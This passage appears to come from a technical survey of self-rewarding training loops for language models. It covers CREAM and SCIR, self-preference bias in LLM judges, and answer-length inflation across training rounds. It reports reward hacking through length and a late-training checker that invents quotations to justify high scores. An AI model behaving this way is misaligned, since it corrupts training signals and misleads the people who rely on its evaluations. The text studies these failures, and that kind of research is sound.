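| Frozen, 9B | 62.7 / 61.3 | 76.5 / 77.8 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 0.442 / 0.454 |
| Frozen, 27B | 73.1 / 72.4 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 0.471 / 0.459 |

The two 9-billion-parameter checkers began with the same weights, so comparing them shows the effect of synchronisation most clearly. On the hard criteria, which resemble the training data, the judge gained 12.9 points with the synchronised checker and 1.9 with the frozen one. On the other tests, at their best checkpoints, the synchronised version led by only 0.9 points on HealthBench and 2.6 on RubricBench, and the two were level on CheckEval. By the end of training, the frozen version was level on RubricBench and well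 ahead on CheckEval, though far behind on HealthBench.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger static checker cannot replace one that changes with the judge. However, the frozen 27-billion-parameter checker produced the better judge on RubricBench and CheckEval, and its results barely declined by the end. The main evidence against it is from HealthBench, where the judge it trained did worse than the untrained model.

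The speed of updates may matter too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which a separate reward model assesses a judge's critiques. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score was 0.5552 when the reward model was updated during training and 0.5493 when it stayed frozen. Updating it too aggressively gave 0.5407, which was worse than keeping it frozen.

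#### When to stop

Liu and colleagues compared the synchronised checker's scores with the true share of correct verdicts, converted to the same scale. The checker's average error fell from 1.64 to 1.03 by step 130, then rose to 1.32 by step 200. Late in training, it gave a 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score.

The judge's accuracy on the hard criteria was still higher at step 200 than at step 130, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem. Its accuracy on the full set of criteria for the same prompts fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. To choose a stopping point, the researchers combined the judge's accuracy A with the checker's average error e, expressed as a fraction of the four-point scale:

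V = ( A + 2(1 − e) ) / 3

The checker's error counts double because the reward depends on the difference between two scores, and both can be wrong. V peaked at 0.742 at step 130 and, based on the figures for step 200, had fallen to about 0.70 by then. People verified the labels used to measure both A and e, so deciding when to stop the loop still depends on human judgement, even though the rewards don't.

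Liu and colleagues then tested whether the better judge could train a better player. They used the 9-billion-parameter judge from step 130 to label preference pairs for Qwen3.6-27B, and the untrained judge to label pairs for a second copy of the same model. Before training, the model scored 80.87% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After DPO, the first player scored 81.46% and the second 79.02%. The first player also did better on two tests of following guidelines and procedures, by 1.6 and 1.8 points. The judge stayed frozen while it labelled these pairs, so the gains support training a judge before using it, whether or not it keeps changing alongside the player.

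## Holding a self-judge to its earlier rankings (CREAM and SCIR)

A self-judge has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. Its choice is then largely noise, but DPO treats it as certain, so the player learns a distinction that does not exist. The same weights judge the next round, so these errors can build up. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) proposed giving the labels less weight when the model and its previous checkpoint rank the answers differently. They reasoned that separate reward models would rank a close pair differently, and that the previous checkpoint can stand in for those models with little extra computation. Unlike Meta-Rewarding, CREAM adds no training on judgements.

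### From two rankings to a softer label

CREAM ranks answers by the implicit reward instead of a prompted verdict, because models with about 7 billion parameters judge poorly when prompted. Each round has these steps:

1. The player writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model ranks the five by implicit reward, measured against the original model as log π_t(y|x) − log π_0(y|x).
3. The previous checkpoint ranks the same answers with the same formula, using π_{t−1} in place of π_t.
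4. The training program compares the two rankings for every prompt and averages the results into one agreement rate, C.
5. The current model's top answer becomes the chosen one and its bottom answer the rejected one. The player trains on this label and on its reverse, weighted by C.

The loss is

loss = C · DPO(chosen, rejected) + (1 − C) · DPO(rejected, chosen)

To compare two rankings, the program uses Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. It then sets

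C = (τ + 1) / 2

which is simply the share of pairs that both versions put in the same order. Five answers form ten pairs. If the current model ranks them A, B, C, D, E and the previous one ranks them A, B, C, E, D, one pair is reversed. Tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 and the agreement rate is 0.9, so the label gets a weight of 0.9 and its reverse gets 0.1.

Ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, so training always pushes the gap wider. The softened loss is lowest when the chosen answer's probability of winning, under the Bradley–Terry formula, equals C. The gap at that point is log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, when C is 0.9, and zero when C is 0.5. Wang and colleagues show that softening the label this way is equivalent to adding a penalty that pulls the model's preference towards 50–50.

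Because the program averages C over all prompts, every pair in a round gets the same weight. If a second prompt had an agreement rate of 0.5, both prompts' pairs would get 0.7. CREAM therefore restrains the whole round instead of targeting the doubtful pairs that motivated it. The researchers also tried a separate rate for each prompt. After two rounds, Llama-3 averaged 82.24% on their tests with separate rates and 83.37% with the shared one. They attribute the difference to noise, since ten pairs give only a rough estimate for one prompt.

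### Five rounds with and without the check

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3 and Llama-2 models of about 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-written examples. They took the prompts for self-training from those examples and from the questions, without the answers, in the training sets of five benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks cover science, common knowledge and social situations, and the fifth is GSM8K.

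The main experiment had two rounds of self-training, and the researchers extended it to five for Llama-3. The table shows Llama-3's average accuracy on the five tests, in per cent, and CREAM's agreement rate.

| | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM | Agreement rate in CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 80.24 | 80.24 | – |
| Round 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 | 0.39 |
| Round 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 | 0.92 |
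| Round 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 | 0.87 |
| Round 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 | 0.89 |
| Round 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 | 0.81 |

Plain self-rewarding peaked after one round and ended more than 11 points below its starting value. CREAM peaked in round three and lost less than a point afterwards. Each round used about 9,600 of 21,000 prompts, so the later rounds must have reused some. The reuse may have contributed to the decline, but it was the same for both methods and only plain self-rewarding collapsed.

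The baseline in this table also ranks answers by the implicit reward, so its collapse is not direct evidence about the prompted judge that Yuan and colleagues used. With a prompted judge, Llama-3 fell to 77.62% after one round and 77.17% after two. Adding CREAM's check raised these scores to 80.18% and 80.59%, roughly where the model had started. For a model of this size, the check kept poor verdicts from harming the model but did not make them useful as training data.

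The weaker Llama-2 shows a similar pattern. Plain self-rewarding lowered its average from 49.35% to 40.08% in two rounds, while CREAM lowered it slightly in the first round and then raised it to 50.51%. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the average fell from 55.41% to 49.33% with the plain method and rose to 57.46% with CREAM.

For comparison, the researchers trained both players with a frozen outside reward model, InternLM2, and used the tests' answer labels to make its rankings more accurate. Llama-2 reached 59.35% with this referee, nearly 9 points more than with CREAM. Llama-3 reached 83.09% in round one and fell to 82.12% in round two, below CREAM's 83.37%. Almost all of that fall came from GSM8K, where accuracy dropped from 80.82% to 76.04%. A good outside referee evidently helps a weak player much more than a strong one.

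#### Does the agreement rate explain the gain?

Smaller updates do not seem to fully explain CREAM's advantage. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping ordinary labels and multiplying the DPO loss by 0.25 or 0.5. After two rounds, Llama-3 scored 81.32% and 81.10%, compared with 80.71% at full weight. A penalty on the squared gap between the two answers' probability ratios gave 81.81%. These changes all helped a little, but the scores were still more than 1.5 points below CREAM's.

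They also replaced the measured rate with a constant, choosing the best from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This gave 80.89% after round one and 81.29% after round two. CREAM scored 0.8 points higher after round one, which is puzzling because it also applies one number to every pair in a round, so a constant close to that number should do about as well. The most likely reason is variation between runs, in which case differences of less than a point mean little. CREAM's 2.1-point lead after round two is more convincing.

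The first-round agreement rate of 0.39 is also a problem, because it gives the reversed label a weight of 0.61, so the player trains slightly against its own ranking. The researchers call this rate acceptable and say it does not lead to heavy reliance on reversed preferences. But their derivation gives the original label a weight of (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. This never falls below one half, so a weight of 0.39 lies outside the theory. If the program did use this weight, the 1.5-point gain in round one cannot have come from learning the model's own preferences.

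Part of the low agreement may result from how CREAM handles the first round. In that round, the previous checkpoint is the original model, whose implicit rewards are all zero, so CREAM ranks by its raw log-probability, log π_0. The current model's score subtracts log π_0, so answers with high probability under the original model tend to rank high on the original model's list and low on the current model's, even if neither model has made an error.

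The published agreement figures are not all consistent, either. A separate comparison of the first two CREAM models gives a rate of 0.73. For plain self-rewarding, the paper reports an average tau of −0.22 and a Spearman correlation of 0.36, which is mathematically impossible for the same rankings of five answers. The accuracy results do not depend on these figures, but the inconsistencies make it harder to tell what the check did in each round.

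### Making two signals in one model agree (SCIR)

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Xin Zhou and colleagues, measures how often a model's implicit reward and its prompted judge disagree, and trains them to agree using a method called Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR). SCIR compares these two signals in the current model, whereas CREAM compares the same signal in two successive models.

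The researchers first ran ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B for three rounds. On newly generated pairs, the two signals disagreed 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time. These rates are close to the 50% expected by chance, so one signal's choice was almost useless for predicting the other's.

The implicit reward and the prompted judge also disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs from the previous round. DPO had just trained the implicit reward to reproduce the labels that an earlier version of the prompted judge gave those pairs. Zhou and colleagues therefore see the disagreement mainly as one between the current prompted judge and its earlier version. They suggest that the judge may have improved and rejected its old labels, or may have failed to improve and given unreliable ones. On RewardBench, the prompted judge was right only about 50% of the time, which favours the second explanation.

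#### How SCIR trains for agreement

Each round starts with 4,000 unlabelled pairs of the player's answers. At every training step, the current model labels the pairs in its batch in two ways. The first uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the implicit reward into a probability that the first answer is better. The second prompts the model as a judge and takes the probability of the word that names the first answer as the winner. To reduce the effects of wording and position, the program averages the judge's probability over two prompts and both orders of the answers.

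Two losses then use these probabilities. The consistency loss pulls one signal towards the other, but only when the signal being copied gives one of the answers a probability above 0.7. It also rewards confidence, because two signals that always gave both answers 50% would agree perfectly but be useless. The DPO loss applies only to pairs where both signals rank the same answer higher.

Suppose the implicit reward gives answer A an 80% chance of being better and the prompted judge gives it 60%. The judge moves towards 80%, but the implicit reward does not move towards 60%, because 60% is below the threshold. Both prefer A, so the player also trains on the pair with DPO. If the judge had given A 40%, it would still move towards 80%, but DPO would skip the pair at that step. If the judge had given A 20%, each signal would move towards the other, because the judge would be 80% confident in B.

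In SCIR, the model relabels pairs throughout training, so the referee changes within a round as well as between rounds. CREAM instead fixes the labels and their weight before each round.

#### Results over three rounds

Zhou and colleagues compared SCIR with three alternatives, all based on iterative DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Player and referee | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
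|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted self-judge | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Mistral-7B, implicit reward | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| Mistral-7B, frozen outside reward model | 10.18 | 12.09 | 14.09 | 15.91 |
| Mistral-7B, SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted self-judge | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR | 22.06 | 28.81 | 34.83 | 35.02 |

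Both players peaked after one round with the prompted self-judge. SCIR kept improving Mistral-7B through round three, but barely improved the stronger Instruct model after round two. SCIR finished 9 points ahead of the frozen outside referee, Skywork-Reward-8B, though the player trained with Skywork did improve in every round. The researchers suggest that Skywork's training data did not resemble the player's answers.

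The gains did not carry over to tests with answer keys. Under SCIR, Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, went from 59.96% to 59.73%, and its GSM8K score from 36.62% to 36.47%. The researchers attribute this to a low learning rate and training prompts unlike those tests. The CREAM paper reports gains on tests with answer keys but no AlpacaEval scores, so the two papers do not show which method works better.

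It is also hard to tell how much of SCIR's advantage comes from consistency, because its judge compares two answers directly while the baseline judge scores each answer on its own, and the two judges learned from different judging examples. SCIR also includes a correction for answer length and a rule for choosing DPO's reference model. No baseline combined the four pairwise prompts with ordinary self-rewarding.

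The researchers removed one part of SCIR at a time for the third round on Mistral-7B. The player reached 22.69% without the consistency loss and 22.43% without the filter on DPO pairs, compared with 24.92% for the full method. It had started the round at 18.49%, so each reduced version kept about two thirds of the gain. These tests don't measure the overall contribution of consistency, because the first two rounds had already trained the signals to agree and no run removed both parts.

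### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Both papers checked their judges against known answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CREAM ranked pairs more accurately than plain self-rewarding, both on RewardBench and on the player's own answers, but its accuracy never exceeded about 70%. Zhou and colleagues found that pairs on which the two signals agreed had more accurate labels than either signal gave alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy on agreed pairs rose over the rounds of SCIR and fell under ordinary self-rewarding. Each method's score covers only the pairs it could label, so the test sets differed.

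Agreement helps only if the two referees make different mistakes. Suppose each judges 70% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent. They agree on 58% of pairs, and on those they are right 84% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every pair and are still right only 70% of the time. Two successive checkpoints share nearly all their training, and SCIR's two signals share all their weights, so we can't assume independent errors for either method. SCIR's consistency loss also reduces any independence between the signals, because it trains each one to match the other's confident mistakes.

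CREAM's figures suggest that successive versions of the model share errors. Its agreement rate reached 0.92, while its ranking accuracy was at most 70%. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the current model would be wrong on at least 30% of them, and the previous model would disagree with it on at most 8%. Both versions would then make the same mistake on at least 22% of pairs. The agreement rate was still 0.89 in round four, when the player's accuracy had begun to fall.

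A bias that stays constant therefore passes the check. If both checkpoints overrate answers that sound confident, they rank those answers alike, C stays close to 1, and the player learns the bias at almost full strength. The check can even penalize a judge for improving. Suppose the previous checkpoint misjudged 30% of pairs and the current one has corrected half of those errors without making new ones. The two agree on 85% of pairs, so C is 0.85. If the current checkpoint had repeated every old mistake, C would be 1, and its worse labels would get more weight. Delayed copies in reinforcement learning have the same limitation.

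Wang and colleagues tested an independent check by replacing the previous checkpoint with the outside reward model for one round. The player still ranked its own answers, and the outside model affected only the weight on the labels. The choice made little difference for Llama-3, which averaged 81.6% with the outside model and 81.7% with the previous checkpoint. Llama-2 rose from 49.4% to 50.2% with the outside model but fell to 48.8% with the previous checkpoint. A previous checkpoint seems to be an adequate check only for a model that already ranks fairly well.

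Training several versions of the same model did not solve the problem. Averaging the rewards from three copies of Llama-3, each trained with a different learning rate, gave 81.34% after two rounds, and using the lowest reward gave 80.98%. Both were slightly better than one plain self-judge, but copies that differ only in learning rate probably share many of its errors.

Later methods reward other kinds of consistency. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, reward a model when the intermediate steps of different attempts at a problem are consistent, on the grounds that correct answers often show this pattern. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a referee for consistency in both its verdicts and its written critiques. It reports better results than the other training methods it tested on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, without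 using human labels in training. These methods still depend on the model's errors being less consistent than its correct answers.

A fixed set of human-labelled examples can detect errors that self-agreement misses. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses such a set to monitor judges in evaluation systems. The current judge scores an example from the set at regular intervals. Because the examples and their labels never change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge, not the answers it receives. The initial gap between the judge's scores and the human labels also serves as a baseline and can reveal a bias present from the start.

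A team running self-play could test every checkpoint on a set like this and keep the examples out of training. The set would show drift and constant bias only on the kinds of answers it contains, so people would have to label new examples as the player's answers changed. That would bring back some of the human work that self-rewarding is meant to avoid, but it would take far less work than labelling every training pair.

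## Whether a judge favours its own model's outputs

CREAM's check cannot detect a bias that successive checkpoints share. One such bias may be *self-preference bias*, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. A preference for those answers is not enough to show bias, because a strong model is usually right when it picks its own answer over a weak model's.

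### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. When two models judged the same pairs, the preference scores they gave their own summaries added up to more than 1. The total would be exactly 1 if both judges applied the same standard, so at least one of them overrated its own summaries, but we can't tell which without human ratings.

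The researchers suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own output from other text, an ability called *self-recognition*, 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and they favoured their own text more as they got better at recognising it. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their verdicts, which could have raised both scores. When the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the summary labelled with their own name, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

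*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes that a judge favours familiar text, whoever wrote it, so it can prefer its own answers without recognising them. The paper measures familiarity by *perplexity*, which is lower when a text is easier for the model to predict. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it. Most of the six open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers, and four did so more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, most judges treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same.

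Wataoka and colleagues also compared judges with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them, and they took the difference, 0.52, as its bias. However, an unbiased judge can also get a high score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 95% of pairs and each human vote is right 90% of the time. People would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of pairs, close to the actual 88%. Most votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, so a perfect judge would agree with only 32% of them, compared with 99% of the votes for it, and would get a bias score of 0.67. The researchers could not test the familiarity explanation on GPT-4, the model with the highest bias score, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

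### Separating bias from better answers

Questions with known answers show whether a judge is right to prefer its own output. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, general knowledge and coding. They looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer. When the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, picked its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong when its rival was right. Judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned before judging.

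Even the 86% may not be self-preference. A model that has misunderstood a problem may favour any answer with the same mistake. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as bias only the extra probability the judge gave its own answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

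The remaining bias was larger in larger models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The first column of results is the average probability that the judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one. The second is how much higher this was than the probability that it chose another model's wrong answer over a correct one.

| Judge | Own wrong answer (%) | Excess (points) |
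|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| 14B | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| 32B | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| 72B | 62.0 | 19.3 |

When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment with this control, the measured bias reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' inferior summaries. But if familiarity causes the bias, a wrong answer from a similar model benefits from it too, so the control removes part of the effect when it subtracts that answer's score.

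#### Comparing judges on the same answer

Another approach is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed it, and all eight models favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 0.53 to 0.62 places. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so the bias did not depend on that information. The method cannot show which ranking was right, because a model may have interpreted its own answer more accurately than the other judges did.

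*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to model families, using judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families that never scored their own outputs. Each family's answers received more support from its own judge than from judges of other families. The difference was 7.6 percentage points for Qwen (62.0% against 54.4%), 7.6 for Yi (49.7% against 42.1%), 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. The Yi judge supported Yi answers less than half the time, so its bias was visible only in comparison with the other judges. Controlling for human verdicts barely changed the effect. The order of the answers was a larger problem, since reversing it changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

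Other recent results are mixed:

- *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, uses both human labels and unrelated judges as controls and finds a bias towards related models in most of the pairings it tested.
- *GAUGE* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges of software agents. It finds a same-family advantage of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, but the two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.
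- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports raw differences from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and finds that the apparent self-preference disappears under control.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds no family preference for any of three answer-writing models after subtracting human scores and the average effect of other judges.

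Self-preference is therefore common but not universal, and its size depends heavily on the judge, the task and the control. A team can't assume that its own self-judge either has or lacks the bias.

#### How much familiarity explains

Familiarity seems to account for much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave to a token from another family. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The researchers caution that this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

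In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the style of the text directly by asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase 100 translations by another system. The paraphrases were worse translations, but the models judged them to be better. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals.

Familiarity, as measured by perplexity, does not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, clearly on coding but barely on medical questions. The bias was also stronger when the judge identified an output as its own. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges' preferences between languages, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4.

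### What the bias does inside a training loop

In most of the loops described so far, the player writes both answers in a pair. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the judge's score for an answer y is

score(y) = q(y) + a · own(y) + c · log p(y)

where q(y) is the quality the judge sees, own(y) is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and p(y) is the probability the judge's model gives to the text. The constants a and c set the strength of the authorship and familiarity biases. If one player wrote both answers, own(y) is the same for both and cancels:

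score(y₁) − score(y₂) = q(y₁) − q(y₂) + c · log( p(y₁) / p(y₂) )

Authorship then has no effect on which answer wins, but the judge still favours text to which its model assigns a high probability, and this pushes the player towards writing such text.

The formula for the best player under a KL penalty shows how this push could build up. If the judge is a copy of the starting model π₀ and all answers are equally good, one round gives

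π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/β)

Any positive c shifts probability toward the answers the model already favours. The self-rewarding theory of Fu and colleagues is the case where c/β is 1 and the score has no quality term. With c/β at 0.5, one round changes the probabilities of three equally good answers from 50%, 30% and 20% to 58.2%, 27.1% and 14.7%.

Later rounds depend on whether the judge is frozen and on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference. The table shows the most likely answer's share in per cent, starting from 50.

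| Judge | KL reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Original model | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Frozen | Previous player | 58.2 | 65.8 | 72.5 |
| Self-judge | Original model | 58.2 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| Self-judge | Previous player | 58.2 | 69.2 | 81.7 |

When the previous player is the reference, the exponent on π₀ increases by 0.5 each round under a frozen judge, but is multiplied by 1.5 each round under a self-judge. Freezing the judge slows the loss of variety but doesn't stop it. In this example, measuring the penalty from the original model, as RSPO does, does more to preserve variety than freezing the judge.

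The size of c in a real loop is unknown. The studies of familiarity compared texts by different authors, and two answers from one player probably differ less in predictability. Real answers also differ in quality, which can outweigh a small familiarity bias.

#### Pairs with different authors

Authorship matters directly when the player's answer competes with another model's. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, for example, the rejected answer can come from the original supervised model. A self-preferring judge would reject the original model's answers too often. This error would be hard to notice, because an improved player should usually beat its older version.

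In the largest original run of Direct Nash Optimization, GPT-4 Turbo was both scorer and teacher, so self-preference would favour the teacher's answers and push the player towards GPT-4's style. AlpacaEval 2 also uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers against its own. The same bias would lower every player's win rate there, but probably by less for a player that had learned to write like GPT-4. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from imitation, and repeating the benchmark with a judge from another model family would help to show how much.

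Human reference answers may be at a particular disadvantage. All three models in the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. A player that judges its own answers with this bias could reject human answers it still needs to learn from.

### Whether freezing the judge helps

A frozen copy of the starting model keeps the preferences it shares with the player, but it does not update as the player changes. If the player develops a new habit of phrasing, the self-judge will come to assign that phrasing a high probability, while the frozen copy may not. The family effect that Awuni and colleagues report suggests that a judge can still favour the player's answers after the two models' weights have diverged.

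Retraining the referee on human preferences may not remove these tastes either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on different base models. Training narrowed the difference in tastes between Llama and Gemma reward models, but Qwen reward models still differed from both after 100,000 preferences. If researchers rebuild the referee from the player's base model each round, it may therefore keep some of that model's tastes.

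Using a frozen judge from a different model family avoids a direct relationship between judge and player, but the judge may still favour the player if the two models behave alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested this with nine judges and 39 models, and Awuni and colleagues cite it as evidence that judges favour functionally similar models. Some errors also fool judges from several families, so choosing a judge from another family is only a partial safeguard.

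No published study seems to have measured self-preference over successive rounds of training. The closest evidence on repeated self-judging comes from Xu and colleagues, who had models revise their own translations up to ten times without changing their weights. A revision was kept only if the model scored it higher. GPT-4's overrating of its own work, measured against one person's ratings of 50 translations, grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale, and Gemini's grew from 9.6 to 17.6. In a separate test, Llama 2 7B picked the best of its own translations, and its overrating was 8.8 points with a single translation and 20.9 when it chose from 32. But picking the highest of several noisy scores increases overrating even if the judge doesn't favour its own text.

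*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) follows a self-judging model through reinforcement learning. Reward errors accumulated and shifted towards scoring answers too highly, which did more harm than scoring them too low. The paper did not compare the model's answers with answers from other sources, so the shift could come from general leniency or worse judging rather than a preference for its own outputs.

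The crossed design that Awuni and colleagues used could settle the question. Researchers would save the player after every round and have each checkpoint judge every checkpoint's answers and those of an unrelated model. If self-preference follows the player, each checkpoint will favour its own round's answers more than earlier and later checkpoints do. The first checkpoint would also show how a frozen judge responds as the player changes. Human labels on a sample would show whether a checkpoint that favours its own answers is biased or correct.

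## Why answers grow longer from round to round

Answer length, unlike self-preference, is easy to measure, and several papers report it for every round. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues say the most common kind exploits writing style, especially length. Many model referees favour longer answers, and repeated selection can turn a small bias into a large change in how the player writes.

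### How a small bias compounds

Suppose a player's answers average 1,500 characters with a standard deviation of 450, and the referee's scores correlate with length at 0.2 for reasons unrelated to quality. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five answers scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the best answer is chosen and the worst rejected, the chosen one is therefore about 0.2 × 1.16 × 450 ≈ 105 characters longer than average, and the rejected one about 105 characters shorter.

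If the next player's answers are as long on average as the chosen ones, they will average about 1,605 characters. The referee then compares these longer answers and again picks long ones slightly too often. If the spread grows in proportion to the average, each round adds 7%, so the average reaches about 1,840 characters after three rounds and 2,750 after nine. Freezing the referee doesn't stop this, because selection depends only on how the new answers rank against one another.

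The bias can be much larger in practice. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* introduced DICE, a self-rewarding method that ranks the player's answers by implicit reward. In its first round, with 16 answers per prompt, the chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The average difference was close to zero in UltraFeedback, the preference data used to train the starting model.

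Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favor longer answers because length often goes with quality in the training data and is easier to represent in a single score than conciseness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between score and length for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, although some of that may reflect better answers being longer. Prompted judges vary in how often they pick the longer answer. In *REPA* (2025), a test of judges on Russian text, GigaChat Lite picked it up to 57% of the time, depending on the type of error, while two other models stayed below 40%.

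The training algorithm can also lengthen answers independently of the referee. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt and spreads the difference evenly over the answer's tokens. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer comes to 0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.0025 if it has 400. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that this encourages longer wrong answers, even though the same arithmetic favours shorter correct ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) treats growing length as a problem whether the rewards come from a reward model or from automatic checks.

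### Lengths in each round

The table gives the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2, in characters. The starting model in the first three rows is the supervised fine-tuned model.

| Player and method | Referee | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding | Self-judge | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, self-rewarding | Self-judge | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |
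| Llama-3-8B, Meta-Rewarding | Self-judge | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | Frozen PairRM | 1,899 | 1,962 | 2,021 | 2,066 | – |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | Frozen PairRM | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 | – |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | Frozen PairRM | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 | – |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | Frozen PairRM | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 | – |

In the original self-rewarding experiment, the last model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the first's. Length grew 42% in the first round of self-training and 64% in the second. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to their results and call for a closer look at whether their method allows reward hacking.

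Answers can grow even longer with a frozen referee. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter player on preferences from the reward model Starling-RM-34B. With ordinary iterative DPO, answers reached about 5,600 characters by round three, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. *AIPO* (2024) split a fixed amount of training data into different numbers of rounds. Iterative training improved the results but worsened the length problem, which, according to the paper, can eventually prevent further improvement.

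Online reinforcement learning can make answers grow close to the maximum length a player can generate. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), this happened when players were trained with PPO against a learned reward model, and also with one method that combined several reward models. A more conservative way of combining them kept answers shorter.

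### Whether changing referees cause more growth

The sharpest growth in the table came from a self-judge, but the 5,600-character answers came from training with a frozen reward model. These measurements therefore don't show that self-judges lengthen answers more than frozen referees do.

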